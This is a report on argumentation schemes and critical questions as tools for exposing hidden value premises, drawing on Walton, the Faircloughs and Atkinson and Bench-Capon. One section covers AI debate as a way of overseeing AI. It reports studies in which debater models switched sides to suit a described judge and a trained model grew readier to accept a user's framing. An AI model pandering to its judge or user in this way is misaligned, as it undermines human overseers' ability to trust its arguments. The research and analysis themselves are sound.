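# Using Argumentation-Scheme Critical Questions to Expose Hidden Value Premises

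## Argumentation schemes, critical questions and hidden value premises

An argumentation scheme is a template for a common kind of argument, such as an appeal to an expert or an argument from a goal to the action that would achieve it. Each scheme has a short list of critical questions, each about one way an argument of that kind can fail. Teachers of critical thinking use the lists to help students probe arguments from newspapers and politics. Researchers in artificial intelligence use them to model reasoning that usually holds but has exceptions.

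Arguments about what to do rest on judgments about what is good or which things matter more, and arguers often leave those judgments out or word them as facts. A well-placed critical question from the lists might also expose such a judgment, whether a person or an AI model is evaluating the argument.

### Schemes and critical questions

An argument gives one or more statements, its premises, as reasons to accept another statement, its conclusion. A small example comes from *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002), a conference paper on software for drawing the structure of arguments. Helen and Bob are hiking in Banff, and Bob points at the ground:

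> These look like bear tracks,
> so a bear must have passed along this trail.

The first line is the premise and the second is the conclusion. Bob also relies on an unstated premise, that tracks like these generally come from a bear. Even with that premise added, the conclusion could be wrong, because pranksters might have planted the tracks. Like most everyday arguments, Bob's is defeasible, meaning that it gives a reason to accept the conclusion for now, but new information can defeat it even if every premise stays true.

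The bear argument is an instance of a scheme called the argument from sign. Its premises are that A is true in this situation, and that B is generally true when its sign, A, is true. Its conclusion is that B is true in this situation. A critical question for Bob would be whether anything other than a bear could have left the marks. Someone who accepts the premises of such an argument should accept the conclusion provisionally. On the standard account, if that person asks a critical question, the argument loses its force until the arguer answers, though who owes whom an answer is disputed.

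*Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* rewrites each of the six critical questions in the scheme for expert opinion as an extra premise. Technically this works just as well as keeping them as questions. Questions have the practical advantage of serving as a memory aid for a listener who has a doubt but cannot think what to ask.

Questions are also useful when the missing premise is a delicate one, because they let the arguer say what it is. If a critic supplies the premise instead, the arguer can deny having meant it and complain of a straw man, an attack on a distorted version of the argument. Some arguers leave things unsaid so that they can make this denial.

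The idea of argumentation schemes goes back to Aristotle's *Topics*, which collected general headings (*topoi*, "places") under which a speaker could look for arguments. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca revived the study of argument types in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). Arthur Hastings set the modern format in his 1963 doctoral thesis. He gave each scheme a conclusion, a set of premises, one of them a general rule linking the others to the conclusion, and a set of critical questions. Douglas Walton's 1996 book described twenty-five schemes in this format, and Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno extended the collection in 2008.

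*A classification system for argumentation schemes*, a survey of the field, reports a count by Feng and Hirst in which five of these schemes made up 61% of the occurrences: practical reasoning, verbal classification, and the arguments from consequences, from examples and from a cause to its effect. The count used a set of 65 schemes from the 2008 book and an online collection of about 660 arguments from newspapers, court cases and similar sources. Practical reasoning and argument from consequences are both ways of arguing for or against an action. Verbal classification puts a thing under a category, and some categories, such as "cruelty" and "waste", already contain a value judgment. Even the most common schemes therefore leave room for value judgments.

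### Fact, value and policy

Bob's conclusion is a claim of fact. It is about how things are, and evidence can support or undermine it. A claim of value is that something is good, bad, or more important than something else. A claim of policy is that someone should do something.

Suppose Helen takes Bob's conclusion and goes one step further:

- A bear has passed along this trail. (fact)
- Turning back would make it less likely that we meet the bear. (fact)
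- So we should turn back. (policy)

A wildlife photographer could accept both facts and walk on faster. Helen's argument also needs the premise that avoiding the bear matters more than finishing the walk, which the photographer rejects. This is a value premise, and it is hidden because Helen relies on it without stating it. Leaving it unstated does little harm on a hiking trail, since nearly everyone shares Helen's view. But in a dispute over rents or drug laws, people rank the things at stake differently, and the hidden premise may be what they disagree about.

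David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Purely factual premises do not by themselves establish what anyone ought to do, a problem philosophers call the is-ought gap. John Searle challenged this in 1964, arguing that if Jones promises to pay Smith five dollars, which is a fact, it follows that Jones ought to pay. A common reply is that this follows only for people who already accept that promises bind, which is itself a value premise. Even if Searle is right about promises, policy arguments can rarely rely on the meaning of a word in this way. An argument for a tax or a ban needs a premise that the result is worth the disadvantages, and if the text does not state that premise, the argument probably relies on it implicitly.

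### Four places where a value premise can hide

*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) works through an argument from the 2016 US election debates: the goal is to make the economy fairer, raising the national minimum wage is a means to that goal, and therefore the minimum wage ought to be raised. Disputes over the minimum wage can illustrate each place where a value premise tends to be hidden. The grouping below is a working one made for this report, not taken from the literature on argumentation schemes.

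- Left unstated: "Raising the minimum wage would cost some jobs, so Congress should leave it alone." The speaker never claims that the lost jobs count for more than the higher pay of everyone who keeps one, but the argument needs it.
- Built into the goal: "Raising the minimum wage would make the economy fairer, so Congress should raise it." The word "fairer" contains a view about who ought to get what.
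- Built into the description of the facts: "Employers are exploiting their workers, so Congress should raise the minimum wage." "Exploiting" reports the low pay and condemns it in the same breath.
- Borrowed from an expert: "Leading economists say that the minimum wage is high enough, so Congress should leave it alone." Economists can estimate what a rise would do to jobs and incomes, but "high enough" also weighs the one against the other.

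In the first example, a listener has to notice that the value is left unstated. In the other three, the value is in the words but is hard to recognize because it looks like an aim everybody shares, a piece of reporting or a professional finding. These can overlap. For example, when an economist testifies that employers are exploiting their workers, the value judgment looks like both reporting and a professional finding.

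The standard questions may not cover all of this. For the argument about a fairer economy, Calvo Figueras and Agerri list questions about whether other goals conflict with fairness, whether another action would achieve it more efficiently, whether raising the minimum wage is practicable, and what else it would cause. The question about conflicting goals could lead a speaker to rank fairness against, say, employment. But a speaker could answer all of these questions at length without explaining why a higher minimum wage counts as fair.

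### Debate as a way of overseeing AI

Hidden values have long been a nuisance in politics and law. They are now also a technical problem because of a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge (in many later experiments, a weaker AI model) then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

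Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. They replace the judge with a fast procedure H that reads statements and returns yes or no. Used alone, H(q) answers only questions q that are easy to compute, the class P. If one AI system may offer a statement x for H to check, the answer becomes "there is an x such that H(q, x)", which covers the larger class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent may reply, the answer becomes "there is an x such that for every reply y, H(q, x, y)", so the first debater wins only with a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate with perfect play answers every question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. A novice cannot tell which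 of two moves by Go masters is better, but can watch the masters play the game out and count the score.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters each committed to a digit, one of them correct, and took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the debater who had the true digit on 88.9% of the images.

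Both results depend on the argument ending in something the judge can check. A debater can choose a misleading pixel but cannot lie about its colour, and H by definition gives the right verdict at the last step. An argument about policy may end in "and that matters more", a claim the judge cannot check in this way. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where judges might not let go of mistaken moral sentiments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues, also lists as an open question whether the central assumption of debate holds for anything other than easily checked facts.

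*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell on the human side of debate, gives a toy example about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that Bali is far too hot, and the second replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The judge is the best authority on that reply, because it concerns the judge's own preferences. But if the first debater had called Bali "unsuitable in January", the judge might have taken that for knowledge about the climate and deferred.

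In debate, the judge is supposed to be able to accept factual claims that the opponent leaves unchallenged. In the informal cat-or-dog games that Irving and colleagues describe, each debater may reveal one pixel, so a debater who doesn't dispute a claim about a pixel in effect admits that it is true. Now suppose that one debater says a housing plan would "damage the neighbourhood" and the other contests only the number of new flats. The judge may treat the damage as settled, even though the judge, or the public on whose behalf the judge decides, should determine what counts as damage, and neither debater has special knowledge of it. The opponent's silence is poor evidence here because a single debate follows one line of argument and may involve premises that both debaters accept and the human does not. Two copies of the same model presumably share many such premises.

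Hidden value premises cause a second problem. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements about values to survive any amount of reflection. When a question depends on one, they suggest that an AI system either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side one takes or return the question to humans for more deliberation. Both options require somebody to notice that the question depends on a disagreement about values. If the value premise looks like a fact, the system will treat the question as one it can answer and won't return it.

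### Debate on contested questions in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have mostly used contested questions that have a right answer, because accuracy can't be measured without one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested judges with strong prior beliefs on disputed factual claims about topics such as COVID-19. After debates, AI judges with assigned personas reached 78.5% accuracy and human judges reached 70.1%.

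In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

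*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models cooperate instead of compete, reducing their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This is attractive for factual disputes, but the judge cannot verify a value premise. If one were found, the judge would still learn what kind of decision was left.

The closest study on questions with no answer key is an earlier one by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers first recorded which side each of four models took when simply asked. They then gave each model a description of a judge with the opposite outlook and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they switched much less often when they had no description of the judge.

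The judge in the actual debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective, but it chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior views strongly influenced its decisions, though some sides may also have been easier to defend. Either way, a debater who guesses the judge's values can rely on them without stating them. Neither this study nor the two experiments on factual claims measured whether judges noticed the value premises in what they read.

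Training models on moral argument may not help much with this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an attempt that did not involve debate. It started with 156 dilemmas mined from classic books, each checked with a logic solver to confirm that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Pairing each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, from Kantian duty to care ethics, gave 780 prompts. The reward for the model's moral arguments came from the model itself. After training, the model was more decisive but also readier to accept a user's framing, which is one of the easier places to put a value that nobody has defended.

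## Practical reasoning: separating goals, circumstances and values

Most policy arguments start from something that a government, a firm or a person wants to achieve. The scheme for such arguments is practical reasoning. Macagno and Walton (2018), in *Practical Reasoning Arguments*, give its basic form, which has two premises:

- Agent A has the goal G.
- Action B is a means of achieving G.
- Therefore A should do B.

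Suppose a town council wants to keep rough sleepers out of the main square. Benches with armrests in the middle would stop people from lying down, so the council concludes that it should install them. Macagno and Walton list five critical questions for an argument like this:

- Alternative means: are there other ways to keep rough sleepers out of the square, such as night patrols?
- Best option: are the new benches an acceptable choice among these, or the best one?
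- Possibility: can the council install them?
- Side effects: would the benches do any harm that the council ought to consider, such as driving people to sleep on the riverbank?
- Conflicting goals: does the council have other goals that the benches might get in the way of, such as attracting visitors?

The council could answer all five questions well. Patrols cost more, the supplier can deliver within a month, a church hall has beds for anyone who would otherwise go to the riverbank, and visitors will still have somewhere to sit. But nobody has asked whether keeping rough sleepers out of the square is worth doing. The goal premise is only that the council has this goal, which becomes true as soon as the council adopts it.

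The question about conflicting goals comes closest, but it compares G only with the agent's other goals, so a bad goal would pass if none of the others conflicted with it. But Fairclough and Fairclough (2011), in *Practical reasoning in political discourse*, give Walton's question as "Should other goals be considered?" and take it to include more reasonable goals that the agent could adopt. With that version, a critic could suggest that the council aim to house people instead. Even so, the critic has to propose the better goal, and the council doesn't have to defend its current one.

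This gap follows from Fairclough and Fairclough's instrumentalism, the view that reasoning works out how to get what we want and that the goal is given within any one piece of practical reasoning. Someone can still question a goal by asking how it fits with another, for example whether making more and more money is compatible with a life free of stress. But that is a new piece of reasoning with its own given goal.

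### The fly and the house

Macagno and Walton quote a 1978 example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz that shows how much the two premises allow when nobody asks any questions. Blowing up a house is a way of killing a fly, so if someone is justified in killing a fly, the scheme leads to the conclusion that they should blow up the house. Raz comments that nothing is wrong with this as far as killing the fly is concerned, and that we find it absurd only because of the other bad consequences. Those consequences make us prefer another method or, if there is none, justify putting up with the fly.

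Two of the five questions, on the best option and on side effects, would defeat this argument at once, because everyone who asks them already thinks a house matters more than a fly. The scheme does not include that judgment, and people may not share one about the benches. One resident may think a colder night for a rough sleeper is a serious side effect, while another hardly counts it. The questions let them disagree, but do not require either of them to state the value premise behind their answer.

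Raz's last step also shows how the question about side effects can defeat a goal, by showing that achieving it would require more sacrifice than it is worth. But this works only against goals that require a lot of sacrifice. A bad goal that requires little may have no side effects that count against it.

One way to repair the scheme is to add premises. Macagno and Walton describe a version adapted from the philosopher Robert Audi, in which the agent must also hold that no other available way of reaching the goal is as preferable, and that there is no sufficient reason against the action. These premises rule out the exploding house example. However, the words "preferable" and "sufficient" now contain the value judgment, and the arguer still doesn't have to say what makes one way preferable to another.

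### Giving values a premise of their own

Isabela and Norman Fairclough work in critical discourse analysis, a branch of linguistics that studies how language is connected with power. In their view, beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so a practical argument always draws on something the arguer cares about. They therefore give values a place beside the goal. Their model has these parts:

- Circumstantial premise: the situation that the agent is in, usually described as a problem.
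- Goal premise: a future situation that the agent wants to bring about.
- Value premise: what the agent cares about, or ought to care about.
- Means-goal premise: if the agent does A, this will presumably achieve the goal.
- Claim for action: the agent ought to do A.

An arguer can add premises about costs and benefits and about efficiency.

The value premise supports the goal and also narrows down the actions. If the goal is to divide a cake among ten children, any way of cutting it will do. Fairclough and Fairclough write that if the arguer adds the value of fairness, only ten equal slices will do. This assumes that fairness requires equal slices. Someone who thinks it fair to give a bigger slice to the child who baked the cake accepts the same value but would cut the cake differently.

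### The 2008 Pre-Budget Report

Fairclough and Fairclough applied this model to a speech that Alistair Darling, the UK's finance minister, gave to Parliament on 24 November 2008, during the global financial crisis. The speech presented the Pre-Budget Report, one of the government's two main economic statements each year. Darling forecast that the economy would shrink in 2009 and that government borrowing would reach £118 billion in 2009/10, about 8% of national income. He argued that the government should let borrowing rise and put £20 billion into the economy by April 2010.

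The main argument comes apart like this:

| Part of the argument | Darling's version |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Britain and every other country face an extraordinary crisis. |
| Goals | Protect families and businesses now, shorten the recession, and repair the public finances in the medium term. |
| Values | Fairness and responsibility, with an implied concern for people's needs. |
| Means-goal premise | Borrowing more will achieve these goals. (Fairclough and Fairclough supply this one.) |
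| Costs and benefits | Doing nothing would make the recession longer and deeper, and would cost more in the long run. |
| Claim for action | The government should let borrowing rise. |

Darling also cited authorities, including the International Monetary Fund, and answered an objection based on the code limiting government borrowing that the government had adopted in 1998. He replied that applying the rules rigidly in the new circumstances would be "perverse and damaging". The circumstantial premise therefore both describes the problem and explains why the government may depart from its own rule.

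A value premise is easier to question once it is stated separately. Fairclough and Fairclough asked three questions about "fairness", a word they count eight times in the speech. First, they asked whether the government should consider other values, which led them to justice and what a just economic system would look like. Second, they asked whether the speech defines fairness persuasively. Darling treats it as fair for everyone to share the losses, whereas many people would think it fair for the bankers who caused the crisis to bear most of them. Third, they asked whether the goals and actions fit the value. In the speech, fairness extends only to softening the recession, not to building a fairer financial system.

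They also asked about the circumstances, in particular whether describing them differently would support different actions. They had already remarked that "global financial turmoil" makes the crisis sound like a natural disaster that nobody is responsible for.

Fairclough and Fairclough offer this as a set of directions an evaluation could take, and it should not be treated as a test of the method. Two analysts questioned one speech, and their objections came mostly from the left. A conservative could raise the same question about the meaning of fairness by asking whether it is fair to leave the debt to future taxpayers. People with opposed politics can both use the question, which counts in its favour, but what they find with it depends on who is asking.

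They also suggest that fairness may be a rationalization, a reason given in public by someone acting on a different one, such as the wish to rescue the existing economic system. This is hard to check, because it depends on what Darling was thinking. A judge could instead remove the value premise and see what the argument loses. The case for borrowing loses little without fairness, because the premise about costs and benefits and the concern for people's needs still support it. Fairness matters more to the question of who gains and who pays. Darling calls a cut in sales tax the fairest approach because it will help everyone. He then says he has chosen the fairest ways to raise money later, which affect those who did best out of the years of growth, and announces a higher tax rate on incomes above £150,000. Fairness therefore means helping everybody in one place and asking more of those who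 gained most in another, and a listener could accept either meaning while rejecting the other.

In *A procedural approach to ethical critique in CDA*, Fairclough and Fairclough (2018) distinguish the concept of a value from people's different conceptions of it. The concept of justice, for example, is roughly that people should get what is due to them. Fairclough and Fairclough found several conceptions of justice in readers' comments on a 2009 *Guardian* article about bankers' bonuses. Some readers argued from desert, saying that the bankers had crashed the economy and deserved nothing. Others wanted the same rules for everyone, so that a failing bank would get no more help than any other failing business. Still others accepted that the bankers were entitled to their bonuses under the existing rules, but objected that the bankers had written those rules themselves. An arguer who says only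 "justice" has stated a value premise without specifying which conception of justice they mean.

The same article widens the model to include duties, rights and obligations among the reasons behind a goal. These bind an agent whether or not the agent cares about them. If the law requires the council to find shelter for homeless people, that is a reason against simply moving them on, whatever the councillors value.

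By this stage Fairclough and Fairclough had closed the gap in the five questions, at least in principle. In *Argument, deliberation, dialectic and the nature of the political*, a reply to critics of their work, they state that a critic can challenge whether an argument's goals and values are acceptable and whether the arguer has described the situation adequately. But they do not expect a single unanswered question to defeat a political proposal. In the 2011 article they accept the rhetoric scholar Christian Kock's point that in politics there are always other means, goals and values, many of them respectable. The government that took office in 2010 rejected Darling's argument on the basis of a different account of the situation and different values. The model can show where the two governments disagreed, but this does not establish which of them was right.

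### A scheme with a slot for the value

Computer scientists reached a similar structure because they wanted software agents that could argue with each other about what to do, so they had to define each part of an argument exactly. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney started from Walton's scheme in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (2006) and found that the word "goal" covered several different things.

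In their example, the speaker is in Liverpool and a friend in London is about to leave for Australia. The speaker decides to catch the 1.30 train and could explain this in any of three ways:

- I want to be in London before 4.30.
- I want to see my friend before he leaves.
- Friendship requires me to see him before he leaves.

Now someone asks whether there is an alternative to the train. If the point is to be in London, the speaker could drive. If it is to see the friend, the speaker could say goodbye at Heathrow Airport. If it is friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough. The answers to the critical question depend on the speaker's reason for the trip, so it matters whether the speaker has stated it.

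Atkinson and colleagues therefore split the goal into three: the new circumstances that the action brings about, the part of those circumstances that the agent wants, and the value that explains why the agent wants it. The resulting scheme is value-based practical reasoning:

- The current circumstances are R.
- Action A would lead to new circumstances S.
- S would achieve the goal G.
- Achieving G would promote the value V.
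- Therefore we should do A.

For the council, R is that people sleep on the benches in the square, A is installing the armrests, S is that nobody can lie down on the benches, and G is that nobody sleeps in the square. The original argument contained nothing that could serve as V. The council now has to choose a value, and it matters whether that value is public safety, trade for the local shops or a tidy square.

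The scheme is most useful for finding hidden value premises at this step, before anyone asks a critical question. The critical questions all assume that the value has already been stated.

### The sixteen questions, sorted

Atkinson and colleagues obtained their questions mostly by splitting up Walton's earlier list of four. The question about alternatives, for instance, became three, because there can be other ways to produce the same circumstances, achieve the same goal or promote the same value. They also added questions about whether each premise is true or possible. The result was sixteen questions, which Macagno and Walton reproduce in the order Atkinson and Bench-Capon used in 2007.

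The table keeps that numbering but sorts the questions by what someone would need in order to answer them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon did not sort them this way, and several placements are debatable.

| No. | Question, in short | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are the circumstances as described? | Facts |
| 2 | Would the action have these consequences? | Facts |
| 3 | Would the consequences achieve the goal? | Facts |
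| 5 | Could something else produce the same consequences? | Facts |
| 6 | Could something else achieve the same goal? | Facts |
| 12 | Are the described circumstances possible? | Facts |
| 13 | Is the action possible? | Facts |
| 14 | Are the consequences possible? | Facts |
| 15 | Is the goal achievable? | Facts |
| 4 | Would achieving the goal promote the value? | Facts and a reading of the value |
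| 7 | Could something else promote the same value? | Facts and a reading of the value |
| 8 | Would a side effect set the same value back? | Facts and a reading of the value |
| 9 | Would a side effect set another value back? | Facts and a reading of that value |
| 10 | Would the action also promote another value? | Facts and a reading of that value |
| 11 | Would the action rule out another one that promotes another value? | Facts and a reading of that value |
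| 16 | Is the value legitimate? | A judgment on the value itself |

The three questions about goals (3, 6 and 15) are factual only if people with opposed values would apply the arguer's description of the goal in the same way. They would do so with "Nobody sleeps in the square", but not with "The economy is fairer", the goal in the minimum-wage argument from the 2016 debates. These questions are in the factual group because the scheme has a separate place for the value, so an arguer who writes "fairer" into the goal has filled in the scheme wrongly. The remedy is to move fairness to V and ask what is left for G, perhaps higher pay for the lowest earners. The model of Atkinson and colleagues, in which a goal is a statement about the world that is either true or false, supports this reading.

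"Possible" in question 13 is also ambiguous. Whether a supplier can deliver the benches is a matter of fact. But when politicians call a policy impossible, they often mean that it would cost too much or annoy too many voters, so they have already decided that the money or the votes matter more. Requiring the answer to name the obstacle keeps the question factual. If the obstacle is money or votes that the speaker doesn't want to lose, the speaker has answered whether the policy is worth it instead of whether it is possible.

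The questions about side effects (8 and 9) are not in the factual group because their answers depend partly on what the council values. Anyone can count how many people move to the riverbank, but whether this sets back public safety depends on what the council means by "safety". If it means the safety of people crossing the square, the move makes no difference, but if it includes rough sleepers, the benches may make the town less safe. Question 11 is partly a matter of accounting, because money spent on benches cannot also pay for hostel beds, but nobody would think to consider hostel beds without some view of what else matters.

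The remaining question, 16, is the only one about the value itself. In practice it is probably among the easiest to pass, although it looks like the most powerful in the list, because arguers choose words that nearly everyone approves of. Safety, fairness and responsibility are all legitimate values, so the council and Darling can both simply answer yes. Question 4 is harder to answer in a word, because to explain how an empty square promotes safety, the council has to say whose safety it means.

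The sixteen questions don't cover every disagreement about values. Answering question 9 can establish that the benches promote safety at the expense of compassion, but none of the questions addresses which matters more. Atkinson and colleagues leave that to the audience, meaning a judge or group with its own ranking of values.

There is also no question about whether a premise offered as a circumstance carries a value. Suppose the council begins its argument with "rough sleepers have blighted the square". Questions 1 and 12 ask whether this is true and whether it is possible. The council can reply with photographs and a file of complaints, and its opponents may agree that every photograph is genuine but reject the condemnation in "blighted". They could answer no to question 1, but then they would seem to be disputing the photographs. The question that Fairclough and Fairclough put to Darling's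 circumstances works better here. If the critic tries a different description, such as "people with nowhere else to go are sleeping in the square", the argument for armrests becomes much less persuasive, although the photographs are the same.

### Is the value-based scheme really an argument?

Macagno and Walton think it is right to include values in the scheme but have two main complaints about how this is done. One is that the scheme lists statements without showing how the premises lead to the conclusion. It does not specify whether the arguer starts from an action and assesses its consequences, or starts from a goal and looks for the best means. It also does not explain how a goal promotes a value, or how this affects the assessment of the action. The critical questions then presuppose the missing links. Question 7, for example, only makes sense if the arguer is comparing the action with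 others.

A resident could agree that armrests would empty the square, that the council wants this, and that it would promote public safety, and still say that the council shouldn't install them because the gain in safety isn't worth what it does to the people who sleep there. The scheme is designed to make values explicit, but it leaves unstated a premise like "this gain in this value is worth the losses it brings", which is itself a value premise.

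A defender can reply that every argument needs a rule that leads from its premises to its conclusion, and that the scheme is that rule. If the arguer wrote the rule down as another premise, someone could ask what links that premise to the conclusion, and so on without end. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, writing about schemes in AI and law, report that Henry Prakken, who works on formal models of argument, sees most schemes as rules of inference that have exceptions. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Argumentation Schemes*, add that Walton's own schemes were meant for analysing ordinary language, where the formal statement need not be very rigorous. These replies seem good enough to show that the scheme is an argument. They do not help a judge decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because a rule with exceptions does not settle whether this case is an exception.

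The formal version of the scheme gives a more technical answer to the complaint that nobody explains how goals promote values. It models the possible states of the world and the joint actions that lead from one state to another. A function δ(q, q′, v) gives +, − or = depending on whether the change from state q to state q′ promotes, demotes or does not affect the value v. There is an argument for an action if it leads from the present state to one where something has changed and δ gives + for at least one value. Whether a value is promoted depends on the change, not just the resulting state. For example, ending up with $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before.

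In the 2007 version, the plus sign was just a label. In *States, goals and values* (2016), Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledged that this explained nothing and replaced the labels with rules. A typical rule has this form:

> v is promoted by the change from q to q′ if the goal g is false in q and true in q′.

For the council, v is public safety and g is that nobody sleeps in the square. An opponent can now see the rule and reject it. Different agents can have different values and different rules about what promotes them, and the paper calls it "highly desirable" to bring such disagreements into the open for debate.

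This partly answers the objection. The model now states the link between goal and value, but nothing in it shows that the link is correct. The paper also allows for defined terms, so that a goal can be satisfied in several ways. It notes that each agent could have its own definitions, but sets that possibility aside. The model would need separate definitions to represent two people who agree about every wage in the country but disagree about whether the economy is now "fair".

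### Sixteen questions in what order?

The other complaint, from Macagno and Walton, is that the sixteen questions have no clear order of priority, so a user has to go through all of them to find the weak point. They accept that the list is detailed, perhaps even exhaustive, as a guide to attacking an argument, but they think it is much less useful for deciding how good the argument is.

The claim about order overlooks Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2007 paper, *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, which had already divided practical reasoning into three stages and sorted the questions among them: represent the problem (questions 2 to 4 and 12 to 16), settle any uncertainty about the present situation (1 and 17), and then choose an action (5 to 11). There were seventeen questions by then because they had added one about whether another agent will do its part.

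But this order suits someone building a model. Questions 4 and 16, on whether the goal promotes the value and whether the value is legitimate, come up in the first stage, together with questions about what is physically possible. The modeler answers them before the agents start to argue. A debate judge needs both questions to stay open during the debate and, if time is short, might do better to begin with question 4 and leave most of the factual questions to the opposing debater.

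The length of the list is less of a problem for a computer, which does not tire. Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, describe a program that uses the scheme and its questions to criticize justifications systematically. But with a model like the one above, somebody first has to enter the values and the rules about what promotes them.

Both camps have broken the scheme into smaller pieces. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon propose schemes that separate facts, values and preferences more clearly and let a critic attack more precisely. Macagno and Walton replace the single scheme with linked schemes at three levels. Arguments for doing something are at the top, arguments that something is good or bad are in the middle, and arguments that classify something are at the bottom. A critic can then directly challenge the level where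 the disagreement lies.

The middle level includes a scheme that Macagno and Walton call argument from values. Its premises are that the agent judges a value to be positive, and that this judgment affects how the agent should assess an action that falls under the value. The conclusion is that the value is a reason to support the action. The scheme states the value premise explicitly, in a separate argument. Macagno and Walton list critical questions for practical reasoning, consequences, rules and classification, but none for the argument from values.

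## Value judgments inside descriptions of the facts

A circumstantial premise can carry a value judgment through its wording or its choice of details. Suppose the council fills in every part of the value-based scheme, naming public safety as its value and explaining whose safety it means. If its argument still begins with "rough sleepers have blighted the square", it has condemned the people in the square before stating that value.

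### Wording and choice of details

Loaded wording is easiest to notice beside another description of the same thing. Walton and Macagno (2008), in *Reasoning from Classifications and Definitions*, quote a complaint that Britain "has been found sucking up to dictatorships". The website they took it from rephrases this as Britain maintaining friendly relations with strong governments, and adds that "found" suggests a guilty secret. Both versions could describe the same embassies and trade deals. Although "sucking up" isn't neutral, Walton and Macagno criticize the polite version, because everyone agrees that dictatorships suppress political rights and "strong governments" leaves this out.

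The rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa collected examples of military language, such as a missile named "Peacekeeper" and neutron bombs described as "radiation enhancement weapons". The missile's name makes it sound like something to approve of. The term for the bombs is so technical that most people won't know what they are being asked to approve.

A listener can sometimes get a loaded word replaced by objecting to it on the spot. In a broadcast interview that Walton and Macagno reproduce, Barry Lynn of the campaign group Americans United criticized the head of a government department for holding a daily religious "ritual". The interviewer objected that "ritual" was a loaded term. Lynn replied "Oh, sure" and called it a prayer session instead. He could still complain that the meetings left some people out without using the word.

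A choice of details is harder to challenge. The council might open with "Last winter we received 140 complaints about people sleeping in the square" and not mention that the town's night shelter closed in October. No word in that sentence is loaded, and the number may be correct. But someone who knows the shelter closed will probably think the town has a housing problem, while someone who doesn't may think it has a nuisance.

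This is an example of framing. Macagno and Walton quote the communication scholar Robert Entman, who defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, in a way that favours a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. A listener can object only if they know what is missing. In a debate, the opponent may supply the missing fact, but only if they know it and expect it to help their case.

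### From a category to a value

When the council calls the situation in the square a blight, it puts the situation into a category and lets the category do the rest. The scheme for this is argument from classification:

- If a thing falls under the verbal category P, it has the property Q.
- This thing falls under P.
- Therefore it has Q.

In the council's case, P is "blight" and Q is something like "the council ought to get rid of it". Macagno and Walton give the scheme two critical questions:

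- What evidence is there that the thing belongs in this category, and is there room for doubt?
- Can it be classified otherwise?

They connect the question about evidence with the choice of details, since a thing may fit a category only because the speaker has left out some circumstances. The question about other classifications challenges the choice of category. One of their examples is killing a man to save several other people, which is an instance of both saving lives and killing.

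A classification matters for a decision when people care about the category, because the argument from values then turns the category into a reason for or against the action. Macagno and Walton give the example of a man who has an affair with a married woman. The affair has something in its favour as a pleasure and something against it as adultery. It is both, so the answer to whether it can be classified otherwise is yes, even though neither classification is wrong.

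The same is true of almost anything, so a judge learns very little from a bare yes. The critic has to suggest a particular alternative and show that it would change the decision. The arguer then has to explain why the original category should count for more, which is hard to do without stating a value premise. For example, the council would have to explain why it matters more that the sleepers are an eyesore than that they are homeless.

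The argument from values came without critical questions, but its premises suggest some. Does the audience also judge this value to be positive? Is the situation an instance of it? Does the situation also fall under a value that counts against it, and if so, which value matters more? Answering the last question requires a ranking that the sixteen questions leave to the audience.

Other lists for classification go further into definitions. The first of the seven questions in Arthur Hastings's thesis is what implicit definition the arguer is using. In *When Meaning Becomes Controversial*, Pruś and Macagno (2024) found that neither his list nor a later one dealt properly with who has the authority to define a word. They proposed eight questions of their own, several with sub-questions. Two of the sub-questions, adapted from Schiappa, bear directly on hidden values: what interests and values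 do the competing meanings advance, and whose are they?

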